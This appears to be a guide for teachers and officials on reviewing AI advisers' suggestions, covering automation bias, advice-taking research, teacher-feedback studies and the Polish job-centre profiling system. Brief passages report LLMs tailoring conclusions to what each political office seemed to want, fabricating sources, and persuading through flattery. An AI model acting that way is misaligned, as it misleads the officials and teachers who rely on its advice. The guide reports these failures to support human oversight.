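# How Teachers and Officials Can Review an AI Adviser's Suggestions

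## What it means to review an AI adviser as one would a human one

Schools and governments now use AI systems to draft lessons, comment on pupils' work, summarise evidence and recommend policies. The teacher or official who receives the result is responsible for it, so they have to check it before using it. Reviewing an AI adviser as one would a human one means questioning its recommendation, comparing it with other options and sometimes rejecting it, as a careful person would with advice from a colleague or consultant.

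A teacher might ask a chatbot for a lesson on comparing fractions for a class of nine-year-olds. The chatbot returns a tidy plan with a starter, a worksheet and a rule for pupils to copy down, which says that the bigger the bottom number, the smaller the fraction. The rule works for 1/3 and 1/4, but pupils who use it to compare 2/3 and 3/4 will get the wrong answer.

An official in a city transport department asks an AI system whether to make the street outside a primary school one-way. The system recommends doing so and adds that collisions fell in other towns after similar changes. Nothing in the answer is obviously false, but the official does not know which towns these were, whether their streets resembled this one, or where the diverted cars went. The teacher can find the fault alone, in a minute, by trying a second pair of fractions, whereas the official needs figures from elsewhere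 and probably someone to argue for a lower speed limit or for leaving the street as it is.

### The basic terms

An AI adviser is an AI system that makes recommendations for a person to decide on. A suggestion is a single recommendation that no one has yet accepted, such as the fractions lesson or the one-way street. The reviewer is the teacher or official who must accept, change or reject the suggestion. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next.

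Many official guidelines ask for a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must act before an AI output takes effect. The phrase does not specify what that person must do beforehand. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, which concentrates on Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, points out that skimming a text and approving it technically meets the requirement. Formal approval without a real examination is known as rubber-stamping.

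Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. AlgorithmWatch quotes a 2025 paper by Medaglia that describes two kinds of mistake this bias causes in policy evaluation. In an error of commission, evaluators accept an AI finding and dismiss contrary evidence, for instance from local experts. In an error of omission, they fail to notice a problem because they assume the system must be right, as when an official never asks where the diverted cars went.

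Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice because it comes from a machine, even when the advice is good. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments that found both this tendency and its opposite, algorithm appreciation.

The aim of a review is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This differs from trusting the system moderately. A reviewer who accepts or rejects each suggestion by tossing a coin relies on the system badly, even if exactly half of the suggestions are good. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), drawing on older research into automation, names misuse and disuse as the two results of badly set trust.

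### What people do with a human adviser

Suppose the one-way recommendation had come from a traffic engineer. The official would ask for his reasons. She would know or find out whether his firm sells road schemes and how his last few forecasts turned out. She might hear from a second engineer or from residents who oppose the plan. If the scheme went wrong, she could call him back to explain, stop hiring him or, in a bad case, sue his firm.

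People do some of this well. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies published between 2006 and 2020. Decision-makers in those studies gave more weight to advisers who had expertise, agreed with one another or sounded confident. They also marked down an adviser who had sounded very sure and then turned out to be wrong.

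They handled conflicts of interest less well. The review describes experiments in which people did not sufficiently discount advice from someone with a conflict of interest. Telling them about the conflict sometimes made matters worse, because some took the disclosure as a sign of expertise and others feared that rejecting the advice would look like distrust. The human comparison is therefore useful as a standard of good practice, but it overstates how well people usually review advice.

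### How researchers measure the weight of advice

Psychologists study these situations with a set-up called the judge-adviser system, in which one person (the judge) decides and another (the adviser) only recommends. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced it. *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) explains that earlier research had mostly covered groups of equals and individuals who decide alone, and that taking advice fits neither case.

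The judge first makes an estimate alone, then sees the adviser's estimate, then gives a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance towards the adviser that the judge has moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the judge adopted it fully. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives the example of a judge who starts at 150, receives the advice 163 and settles on 155. The judge moved 5 of a possible 13 steps, so the weight is 5/13, or 0.38. This judge could be an official estimating the number of cars per hour on a side street. For decisions without numbers, researchers usually count how often the final choice matches the advice.

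The formula doesn't measure whether the advice deserved the weight it was given. A weight of 0.38 was too low if the true figure was 163, but any movement towards the adviser was a mistake if the true figure was 140.

Kämmer and colleagues report that in estimation tasks, people move on average about one-third of the way from their own estimate toward the adviser's. A common benchmark is to weight the two equally, because combining independent estimates tends to improve accuracy. Researchers call the tendency to give advice less weight than this egocentric discounting. Treffenstädt, citing Bonaccio and Dalal's 2006 review, *Advice taking and decision-making*, counts it among the most robust findings in the field.

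There are competing explanations for why people discount advice. People know the reasons for their own opinion but often don't know the adviser's. They may also believe that their own judgement is better. *Receiving other people's advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more, and that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own view. Other studies in the 2023 review point to fear of looking incompetent, regret at having followed bad advice, and reluctance to use unsolicited advice. Discounting can also be sensible, since advisers may want something different from the person they advise. An adviser's past conduct matters too. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that people form a view of an adviser quickly, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

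The one-third figure does not transfer directly to a classroom or a ministry, because the typical experiment takes minutes and involves strangers, whereas advice in an organisation may take months and passes between people who will meet again. When participants chose between two options instead of estimating a number, the evidence for discounting was weaker and they frequently adopted the advice. Deciding whether to click "accept" on a lesson plan looks more like a choice than an estimate. Participants who had not made their own estimate first also ended up closer to the adviser, and a teacher who opens the chatbot before thinking about the lesson similarly starts without an answer of their own.

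### What changes when the adviser is a machine

Researchers now use the same three steps to study AI advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with several AI advisers at once, describes the method as widely adopted. The results give little reason to expect people to discount a chatbot's advice as they discount a stranger's.

Jones and colleagues gave participants 30 hard two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, then let them discuss five of these with an adviser before answering again. In the experiment that compared LLM and human advisers, participants relied on LLMs 83% of the time and on other people 65% of the time. Participants who learned after each conversation whether their answer was correct followed an accurate model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded participants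 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%, though the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive.

A separate group of students who tried the questions beforehand got 47% right, about as many as they would by guessing, so participants in this study had little knowledge to check the advice against. A teacher who knows fractions has much more knowledge to check an AI's suggestions against. The official with the one-way street is more like the participants who got no feedback, because collision figures may take a year or more to arrive.

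Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, asked 69 participants to play a city manager who forecasts municipal figures. When two AI systems each offered a recommendation, participants gave their own first judgement only about one-third of the weight. Participants in the older experiments with one human adviser gave theirs about two-thirds. The comparison is loose because two recommendations influence people more than one. People can also prefer an adviser without following its advice more. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred the AI's advice but made the same donation decisions as people who had human advice or none.

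### What carries over to an AI adviser, and what does not

The official can still ask for reasons, and a machine's answer is often useful. AlgorithmWatch had LLMs rate an argument for nuclear power and changed only the organisation named as its source. The rating was 0.78 out of 1 for a university economics institute and 0.58 for an energy foundation that normally opposes nuclear power. The stated reason for the lower rating was that the view was out of character for the foundation. A reviewer can see that this is a poor reason, since an argument that has won over an opponent may be all the stronger. But a stated reason is also generated text and may not describe how the model arrived at its rating, so its value depends on what the reviewer can check.

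Reviewers can also ask an AI adviser for alternatives, as they would a human one, through anything from a simple follow-up question to a formal debate between two AI systems. This costs less than it does with people, since a second engineer, for example, must also be paid.

A reviewer can ask an AI adviser for sources, as they would a human one, but then has to open each source and find the claim in it. A reference alone is not proof, because LLMs can fabricate sources and figures in fluent, confident prose, as Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) warn in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, a policy brief from Stellenbosch University.

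To check the engineer's interests, the official asks who pays him. A chatbot has no shares in a road-building firm, but its answers can lean towards whatever the user seems to want, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. AlgorithmWatch gave an LLM two emails about AI regulation, one from the office of a centre-left German politician who favoured strong rules and one from the office of a centre-right politician who worried about them. Both asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The LLM told the first office that the evidence better supported strong regulation and told the second that it better supported caution, each time with "medium" confidence. The tests were small and not all of them showed this effect, but an official who consults a chatbot still has to check what her question reveals about her own views.

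Three things do not carry over from human advisers to AI ones. The first is personal stake. An engineer who gives bad advice loses standing, and that prospect makes him careful. Nothing happens to a language model when a fractions lesson it suggested fails. Its provider may eventually lose a customer, but that loss is only weakly tied to any one suggestion. One advantage of having no person involved is that a reviewer can reject an AI suggestion without offending anyone. Earlier researchers, as Treffenstädt reports, proposed that people take at least a token amount of advice so that the adviser will keep helping.

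The second difference is liability. Unlike the engineer, an AI system cannot share the blame for the one-way street, so the blame falls on the official, her department and perhaps the provider.

The third is a stable record. Ten good forecasts from an engineer are some evidence about the quality of the eleventh. But a provider can replace the model behind an AI product without changing the product's name, and the ten good answers then belong to a different system. Even without an update, the same question may get a different answer, because an LLM selects each word or word fragment from a range of probabilities. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* adds that the user helps to shape what the model produces, so one teacher's good experience may not hold for a colleague. Whole tools can also disappear. Redbox, a chatbot that the British government built for its own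 officials, had over 6,000 users in summer 2025, but by October the government was winding it down.

A track record for an AI adviser is worth keeping only if it includes the version, the date and the kind of task. It goes out of date whenever the adviser changes, so the reviewer has to rely less on the adviser's reputation and more on checking each suggestion.

### The objection that the comparison is a category error

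Fourie and colleagues reject the human comparison altogether. They call understanding an LLM in human terms a "category error", because an LLM reproduces the patterns of human communication but is a different kind of thing. They prefer to compare it with a calculator, although a calculator returns an exact number and an LLM returns a plausible continuation of a text. In their account, neither understands what it is doing. They conclude that using an LLM's output without saying so is not plagiarism, because the output has no human author. The duty to disclose must therefore rest on other grounds, chiefly the legitimacy of the resulting policy.

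Their own guidance for policymakers consists of five principles, whose initials spell CRAFT:

- Control: people and institutions decide what the LLM does and on whose infrastructure, and stay able to do the work without it.
- Rigour: everyone treats the output as unverified until someone has checked it against original sources and tested it with human expertise.
- Accountability: a named person answers for each decision to which the LLM contributed, and cannot pass that responsibility to the model.
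- Fairness: policymakers identify the groups and views that the model under-represents and bring them in from other sources.
- Transparency: policymakers state where and how they used the LLM, in more detail as its role moves from wording to substance.

The brief argues for these principles but does not test them, so it offers no evidence that ministries catch more errors after adopting them.

The objection still matters in practice, because habits that work with people can fail with a chatbot. An official can learn something from an engineer's confident tone because the engineer will face consequences if he is wrong. A chatbot faces none, so the official can't give the same weight to its confidence, its apologies or its promises to be more careful next time. Flattery is another danger, since it was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

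But one can debate advice without treating its source as a person. When the official asks which towns saw fewer collisions, and what happened on the neighbouring streets, she is testing a claim, and whether the figures support it doesn't depend on who made it. Judge-adviser research has long worked this way. Treffenstädt notes that in many of its experiments, the "adviser" is just a series of computer-generated numbers or advice left over from an earlier study.

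Fourie and colleagues leave room for this. They describe an LLM's synthesis as a first view for experts to question, and they suggest using LLMs in turn to question human interpretations. Their comparison with a calculator fits poorly here. Nobody asks a calculator for the best case against its answer, because an exact answer has none, but a plausible text may have a very good one. The remaining objection is that the word "adviser" may itself invite people to trust the system as they would a colleague. That worry is reasonable, and it concerns the reviewer's attitude more than the procedure. The teacher who tries the rule on 2/3 and 3/4 has questioned the suggestion thoroughly without forming any opinion of the chatbot.

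## How teachers and officials treat AI suggestions when review is not designed

Reviewers who are simply told to check an AI adviser's output have to decide how closely to look. Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, studied 117 teachers in that position. The teachers used Tutoria, a feedback platform that works with Moodle and Google Classroom. The researchers compared 1,349 AI-written comments on students' short answers with the versions the teachers sent.

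A teacher using Tutoria first reads the student's answer and tags all or part of it as correct, partially correct or incorrect. A language model receives the question, the answer and the tag, and drafts a comment. The teacher can then send the draft unchanged, edit it or write a new comment. Teachers sent 1,050 of the drafts (77.8%) unchanged.

This acceptance was not wholly passive, because the teachers had already judged each answer before the AI wrote anything. The tag is a small first view, meaning a judgement that the reviewer records before seeing the suggestion. A chemistry teacher who has marked an answer as wrong has no reason to dispute a comment's verdict that it is wrong. But the tag does not cover the explanation, so the comment can still give a false reason for that verdict, and the teacher will notice only by reading it.

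Fifty-seven teachers, or 49%, never edited a draft, while the most active tenth edited about two-thirds of theirs. Some of the 49% probably made no edits only because they handled few drafts. Teachers handled 11.5 drafts each on average, but the numbers varied so much that a few teachers must have handled a great many and most only a handful. A teacher who edits 22% of drafts in the long run will still send three in a row unchanged almost half the time.

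The data also mix ordinary classes with controlled studies of the platform. All the comments are about short answers, so the percentages may not hold for essays or lesson plans.

### What the teachers' edits changed

Most edits made the feedback shorter. The drafts that teachers edited averaged 48 words before editing and 41 after, while those they left alone averaged 42. The edited comments mostly kept the original content, scoring 0.88 against the drafts on a measure of similarity in meaning, where identical texts score 1.

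Borchers and colleagues also sorted the comments by type. A corrective comment tells the student whether the answer is right, or gives the right answer, with little explanation. A high-information comment adds explanations, strategies or prompts that help students monitor their own work. Of the drafts that teachers edited, 60% were high-information before editing and 48% were afterward. Of the drafts that teachers left alone, 58% were corrective.

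Shorter feedback is easier to read, but it may leave out an explanation the student needed. The researchers did not measure what students learned from either version, so the edits show what teachers preferred but not whether the feedback improved.

A few edits went further. One teacher replaced congratulations on a correct statement with a remark that the answer was generic and incomplete. Another kept the verdict but added a warning about plagiarism, and a third replaced an English comment with one in Brazilian Portuguese. Ideally, a reviewer who knows the class would make corrections like these, but the researchers give them as examples and do not count them.

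### What an acceptance rate leaves out

The researchers did not record which drafts contained mistakes, so the 77.8% figure does not measure how well the teachers reviewed them. They warn that a teacher may accept a draft without agreeing with it, because of time pressure or the effort of editing.

Suppose three teachers each receive 100 drafts and send 78 unchanged. The first corrects every faulty draft. The second doesn't read the drafts and changes 22 at random. The third receives only good drafts but rewrites 22 to suit her style.

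| Teacher | Faulty drafts received | Faulty drafts sent unchanged | Good drafts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the faults | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Edits at random | 22 | about 17 | about 17 |
| Edits for style | 0 | 0 | 22 |

All three have the same acceptance rate, but only the second is rubber-stamping. A 99% rate would be appropriate if 99% of the drafts were good and the teacher had stopped the rest. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which suggestions were wrong, so tests of review quality use seeded errors, which are mistakes the tester has placed in the suggestions.

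Some evidence suggests that the Tutoria teachers did not edit at random. Borchers and colleagues trained a program to predict, from a draft's text alone, whether a teacher would edit it, and tested it on teachers who were not in the training data. Given one edited and one unedited draft, the best version picked out the edited one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range from 54% to 77%. The teachers may also have been reacting to the length of the drafts and not their accuracy.

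### How many planted errors get through

Other researchers deliberately gave teachers wrong suggestions. The largest of these experiments is reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026). According to the news site Silicon Canals, 1,339 serving teachers in Greece took part. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in their own subject, with a recommended mark of five. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI grading system had. The mark was too harsh for students with four of five answers right, whose fair mark was eight, and too generous for those with only one right, whose fair mark was two.

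The researchers measured how far each teacher's final mark was from the fair mark. When the recommendation was too harsh, this distance was on average 22% larger among teachers who thought it came from an AI than among those who thought it came from a colleague. When the recommendation was too generous, its supposed source apparently made no difference.

The extra error therefore affected students who had done well. Lack of subject knowledge probably does not explain it, since the exercises were in the teachers' own fields and both groups saw the same work. But the result is an average distance, so we cannot tell from it how many teachers simply accepted the five.

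Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, counted the errors that got through. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. In this experiment, effective praise names something specific the student did and links it to effort, so "good job" doesn't qualify. Each participant judged 20 examples without AI and 20 under each of four AI displays, which labeled the praise "correct" or "incorrect" with or without an explanation. The researchers arranged for the AI to be wrong on four examples in each set of 20.

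The table gives the share of wrong judgements on the examples where the AI was wrong.

| What the participant saw | Trained tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| AI label only | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| AI label with written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% |

The AI's mistakes were on hard examples, which tutors got wrong about half the time without any help (first row). The bare label therefore accounted for only about 14 percentage points of their 66% error rate. Written reasons made them more likely to follow wrong labels, even though tutors spent about ten seconds on an example with written reasons and six on one with a bare label.

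Specialists whose whole task is to look for errors also miss them. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates videos of teaching. The researchers planted errors in its ratings and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught bigger errors more often, noticing 29% of those two points off and 55% of those four points off.

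Missed errors did less damage in that study than the figures suggest, because the experts had their own ratings and rarely changed them after seeing the AI's. A teacher who sends an AI-written comment has no version of her own, so any error she misses reaches the student.

All three experiments concern marks or ratings, for which researchers can set the right answer in advance. Faults in a lesson plan are often harder to define. The rule about fractions is wrong for 2/3 and 3/4, but whether a starter activity takes too long depends on the class.

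### When reviewers reject good advice

Reviewers also reject correct suggestions. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the AI labeled 80% of the examples correctly. Tutors were right on 69.6% without the AI and 70.3% when they saw its labels, so on average they would have done better by copying every label.

The online participants gained more from the AI because they followed it more consistently, reaching 74.2% with the bare labels. The trained tutors resisted wrong labels better but often overrode correct ones too, so their training brought little net benefit. However, their average age was 22, and they may not represent teachers with decades of practice.

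Two senior tutors set the correct answers in this experiment, and a learning scientist settled the cases where they disagreed. Competent people may therefore disagree about some of the "correct" labels that participants rejected. The result also does not justify copying an AI's labels in a school. A reviewer who copies every label passes on every error, and a school can find out how often its AI is wrong only by checking. The researchers knew that their AI was right 80% of the time because they had set that rate.

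Teachers sometimes have good reason to reject an AI's suggestions. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 teachers in Washington State who tried an AI grading tool in their own classes. Many valued its written comments as a first draft but distrusted its scores. One teacher found that the tool had scored some students out of 20 on an assessment worth 10 points. An engineering teacher found that it deducted points for things not in the rubric, the list of criteria for marking the work. These teachers rejected the part of the output in which they had found faults and kept using the rest, so they were not showing algorithm aversion.

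The same teachers were less critical of the AI-written rubrics. Of the 13 who returned a survey, most made minor changes and none reported major ones. In 18% of the responses, teachers called the feedback incorrect or misleading, and in another 24% they called it vague or unhelpful. Each teacher counted equally, and with so few teachers, each percentage represents only two or three people.

A better measurement of unjustified rejection comes from medicine. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested professional radiologists. Access to AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent. A radiologist and an AI that examine the same scan share much of their evidence,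 so their agreement confirms less than agreement between separate sources. A teacher and an AI that read the same essay are in a similar position, because its fluent style may mislead both.

The radiologists did benefit from contextual information that the AI lacked. The plagiarism warning in the Tutoria study is a small example of the same advantage, because it came from the teacher's wider knowledge and not from the draft.

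### How officials and citizens respond to the source of advice

A central question for government is whether people defer to advice because a machine produced it. Public-administration researchers tested this in two experiments. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Automation bias would have led the first group to follow the prediction more often, but the researchers found no evidence in either experiment that this happened.

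The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype is called selective adherence. It appeared whether the advice came from the algorithm or the human expert, so replacing the expert with the algorithm would not have removed it.

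When the researchers repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, they again found no automation bias, but this time they found no selective adherence either. They suggested that officials were more alert because of a recent scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, in which an algorithm had played a part. The evidence therefore shows that selective adherence is a risk, but not that officials usually behave this way.

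An overall acceptance rate would hide the problem. An official who accepts 95% of unfavourable predictions about one group and 65% about another group of the same size accepts 80% overall. An agency would have to compare the acceptance rates for each group to see the difference, and also how often the predictions about each group were right.

More recent label experiments have mostly tested the public. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policies, including one that would let colleges pay student athletes. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the messages shifted participants' views by almost 10 percentage points on average. The messages were equally persuasive whether the label named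 an AI or a human expert as the author, although most participants believed the label.

An official who reads a briefing knows more about the subject than most of the public and has a duty to check it, so the 10-point figure does not apply to a ministry. But the experiment gives little reason to expect labeling a briefing as AI-generated will by itself make readers more critical.

The Greek teachers did respond to the label, but only when the recommended mark was too harsh. The results differ, perhaps because marking an exercise, predicting a colleague's performance and forming a view on college sport require different knowledge, and an AI may seem more competent at one task than at another.

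### Unemployment profiling in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three categories. A person's category determined what help they could apply for. *Poland*, an AlgorithmWatch article by Jędrzej Niklas, describes how the program worked.

The program used 24 pieces of information about each person. Eight, including age, gender and disability, came from registration, and the rest came from an interview at a computer. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to match each answer to a fixed list. The list for the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 options.

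The first category, for people likely to find work quickly, held between 2% and 5% of the unemployed. About two-thirds went into the second, which received most of the resources. Around 30% went into the third, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and local centres had little to offer them. An error could therefore deprive someone of most of the available help, and the unemployed had no right to challenge the computer's decision.

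The program was originally meant to advise clerks. It displayed a category, which the clerk could accept or refuse. Early statistics indicated that clerks refused just under 1 in 100 results. Most clerks lacked time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

Staff accepted suggestions at this rate despite doubts about the system. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

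The override rate also doesn't capture all of the clerks' influence. In many offices the computer's result was effectively the decision, in others it was one part of a wider assessment, and sometimes staff adjusted decisions to what the unemployed person expected. A clerk could also affect the category before the program calculated it, by choosing which of the 22 obstacles to record. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* likewise points out that the software was supposed to standardise decisions but still required staff to use a great deal of discretion.

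Poland's Supreme Audit Office, which oversees public spending, found that the system was ineffective and could discriminate. Single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third category. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled more narrowly that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the program could use. The government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

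The clerks' power to refuse a result thus did little to correct the system, and the pressure to end it came largely from auditors, courts and campaigners. The scoring program was much simpler than a language model, but the clerks agreed with it because they lacked time and feared blame, and neither reason depends on the technology. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, sorts the influences on staff oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

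### Why both mistakes occur

Reviewers can accept AI suggestions too readily or reject them too readily. These mistakes have different causes, and the same reviewer can make both. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which surveys earlier research, reports that complex tasks and time pressure may make people rely too much on automated advice. The reviewer's experience and self-confidence also matter. Which mistake is more likely depends on the type of task and how much of it the system automates.

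The survey also reports that social accountability, or expecting to answer to others for a decision, reduces automation bias. In Poland, clerks' fear of having to answer for a decision had the opposite effect, probably because they expected more trouble for departing from the computer's result than for accepting it. Accountability is likely to encourage scrutiny only if reviewers have to give reasons for accepting suggestions as well as for rejecting them.

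Familiarity can weaken scrutiny as well. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) summarises his own research on people who worked with AI assistance over time. Reliance grew with systems that gave direct answers instead of helping people think a problem through. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people missed even obvious errors. This fits ordinary experience with any reliable assistant, since a teacher who finds nothing wrong in forty comments has little reason to read the next one closely.

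Reviewers may also reject good suggestions. People tend to discount advice in general, and a visible mistake, such as a score out of 20 for a 10-point test, can make a teacher distrust scores that are correct. Expert reviewers may override the AI in cases where it would have helped, as the tutors did.

Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would therefore make them catch more errors but also reject more good suggestions. Suppose the *EduPanel* experts checked 100 ratings, of which 20 were wrong. At the rates in that study, they would object to about nine of the wrong ratings and eight of the right ones, so nearly half of their objections would be mistaken. To catch more errors and reject fewer good ratings, they would need help telling right ratings from wrong ones, such as better evidence or more time with each rating.

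## Deciding what to review, who reviews it and what the law requires

Extra time and better evidence help only if reviewers use them on the suggestions that need them. A school or government department therefore has to decide how much review each kind of suggestion needs, assign people to do it and find out which laws apply, preferably before anyone uses the chatbot.

### Sorting suggestions by the damage a mistake could do

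Which suggestions to review depends mostly on whom a mistake would affect and whether anyone could undo it. A clumsy sentence in an internal email affects a few colleagues, and the sender can correct it in a minute. A wrong rule about fractions affects a whole class. The teacher can correct it next week if she notices, but some pupils may go on using it. A badly chosen one-way street affects everyone who lives nearby. The city can take down the signs, but it can't undo a collision on the street that received the diverted cars.

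| Level | When to use it | School example | Government example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light check | A mistake affects few people and is easy to correct | A timetable for a staff training day | A summary of an internal meeting |
| Full review | A mistake reaches pupils or the public, or feeds into later decisions, but someone can still correct it | A lesson on comparing fractions | A summary of evidence for a briefing |
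| Debate with a second person | A mistake could seriously harm someone, affect many people or be hard to reverse | Moving a pupil to a lower maths set | Making the street outside a school one-way |

In a light check, the reviewer verifies a few specific facts. A full review also covers the reasoning, the sources and at least one alternative. In a debate, a second person argues against the suggestion, or for another option, before anyone decides.

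When the answers to the two questions lead to different levels of review, the more demanding level is safer. For example, moving a pupil to a lower set affects only one child, but it may shape years of their schooling.

The level of review depends on how the tool is used, not on the tool itself, since the same chatbot can write the timetable and recommend a pupil's set. The level has to rise when the use changes, for instance when an official copies a paragraph from an internal note into a minister's speech.

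A teacher who is behind with marking has a reason to call every suggestion minor, so the school should set the level of review for each kind of task in advance. The school shouldn't leave this decision to the AI adviser either. The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that automated systems often can't detect the limits of their own abilities, so they may not alert anyone to an unusual case.

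### When a light check or a sample is enough

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (16 June 2026) describes a light check for low-risk internal work. The reviewer scans the output and verifies the facts that would cause harm if they were wrong, mainly names, dates, amounts, thresholds, policy references and any conclusions. Before releasing the text, the reviewer should be able to say honestly that they accept responsibility for any mistake.

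Oregon also asks for written requirements for each use of AI, covering what people must review, who may review it and who gives final approval. A log of reviews is optional, and an existing step, such as signing off on a document or closing a ticket, is often enough.

This keeps paperwork down, but a signature, like a click in Tutoria, does not prove that anyone read the text. That matters little for a training-day timetable, but in a full review the reviewer should also write a decision record, a short note of what the AI contributed, what the reviewer accepted or rejected, and why. Oregon asks for more detailed requirements and specific safeguards for higher-risk uses but does not say what they should be.

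Oregon accepts sampling for repetitive processes, such as using AI to turn scanned documents into text. But a sample can miss rare errors. Suppose a department scans 1,000 parking permits and the software misreads ten. An official who checks 50 at random has about a 60% chance of finding no errors. She would have to check about 260 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The EDPS also warns that reviewers usually examine a sample after the decisions have taken effect, and people whose cases fall outside it get no protection. It adds that the system may work worse for a small group that the sample barely covers. If 40 of the 1,000 permits are handwritten, a random sample of 50 will contain two of them on average. The EDPS therefore recommends samples that represent different groups, with more checks where the risk or the system's uncertainty is high.

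Checking a sample is enough when the task is repetitive, each mistake is small and someone can correct it later. It works poorly for lessons and policy advice, because each suggestion raises different problems. But a second person can sample suggestions that a colleague has already reviewed in full. For example, a head of maths might read five of the forty AI-drafted comments that a teacher has checked each month.

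### Who reviews, and what they need

The owner, who in the school is the class teacher, uses the AI and answers for the result. The checker is a second person, such as the head of maths, who examines what the owner accepted and why. A subject expert answers questions that neither of them can settle. The transport official, for example, may need an engineer to tell her whether collision figures from a town with wider streets apply to her own town. The engineer advises her but does not approve the scheme.

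A light check needs only the owner. In a full review, the owner also consults an expert on anything she doesn't know enough to judge. In a debate, the checker takes part before the owner decides. All three people need competence, time and information, and the owner and checker also need the power to refuse a suggestion.

Competent reviewers need to know the subject and how the AI tends to fail. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers examples of wrong recommendations during training, because research suggests that experiencing failures directly can reduce automation bias.

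The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, asks organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload. In *Human review*, it also calls for reviewers who are independent and can influence senior decisions. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, gives the example of a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but adds fifteen minutes of checking by an experienced colleague. A department should therefore count the checker's hours as well as the owner's.

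The reviewer also needs something outside the suggestion to compare it with. Hopkins describes a court case, Arbuckle v Tanner, in which AI-generated transcripts carried the name and signature of a transcriber who had not made them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript and found 39 discrepancies that rereading the first transcript would not have revealed.

A reviewer has the power to refuse when they can reject a suggestion without fearing punishment. The EDPS reports that some local managers in the Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited refusals. The ICO asks organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. Reviewers should also have to give reasons when they accept a suggestion, because otherwise refusing takes more work than accepting.

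The owner should also control what is sent after approval, either by sending the final version herself or by confirming that it is the one she approved. Hopkins describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found invented legal authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version, but the court received the uncorrected draft.

### Assumptions about oversight that often fail

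When reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to treat the system as if it operated on its own, even if a person makes the final decision. Many organisations assume that a decision isn't automated as long as a person makes it. The EDPS lists this among other common assumptions about human oversight and gives a case in which each one failed. For this one, it cites a program that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the rating.

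The people who oversee a system also can't always change its results. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Reviewers with that power may still work towards a goal other than accuracy. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax and welfare records and sent people notices of supposed debts. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but managers set targets that put volume ahead of accuracy, and many staff processed notices without a proper review. A school that judges teachers by how quickly they return AI-drafted feedback would create a similar incentive.

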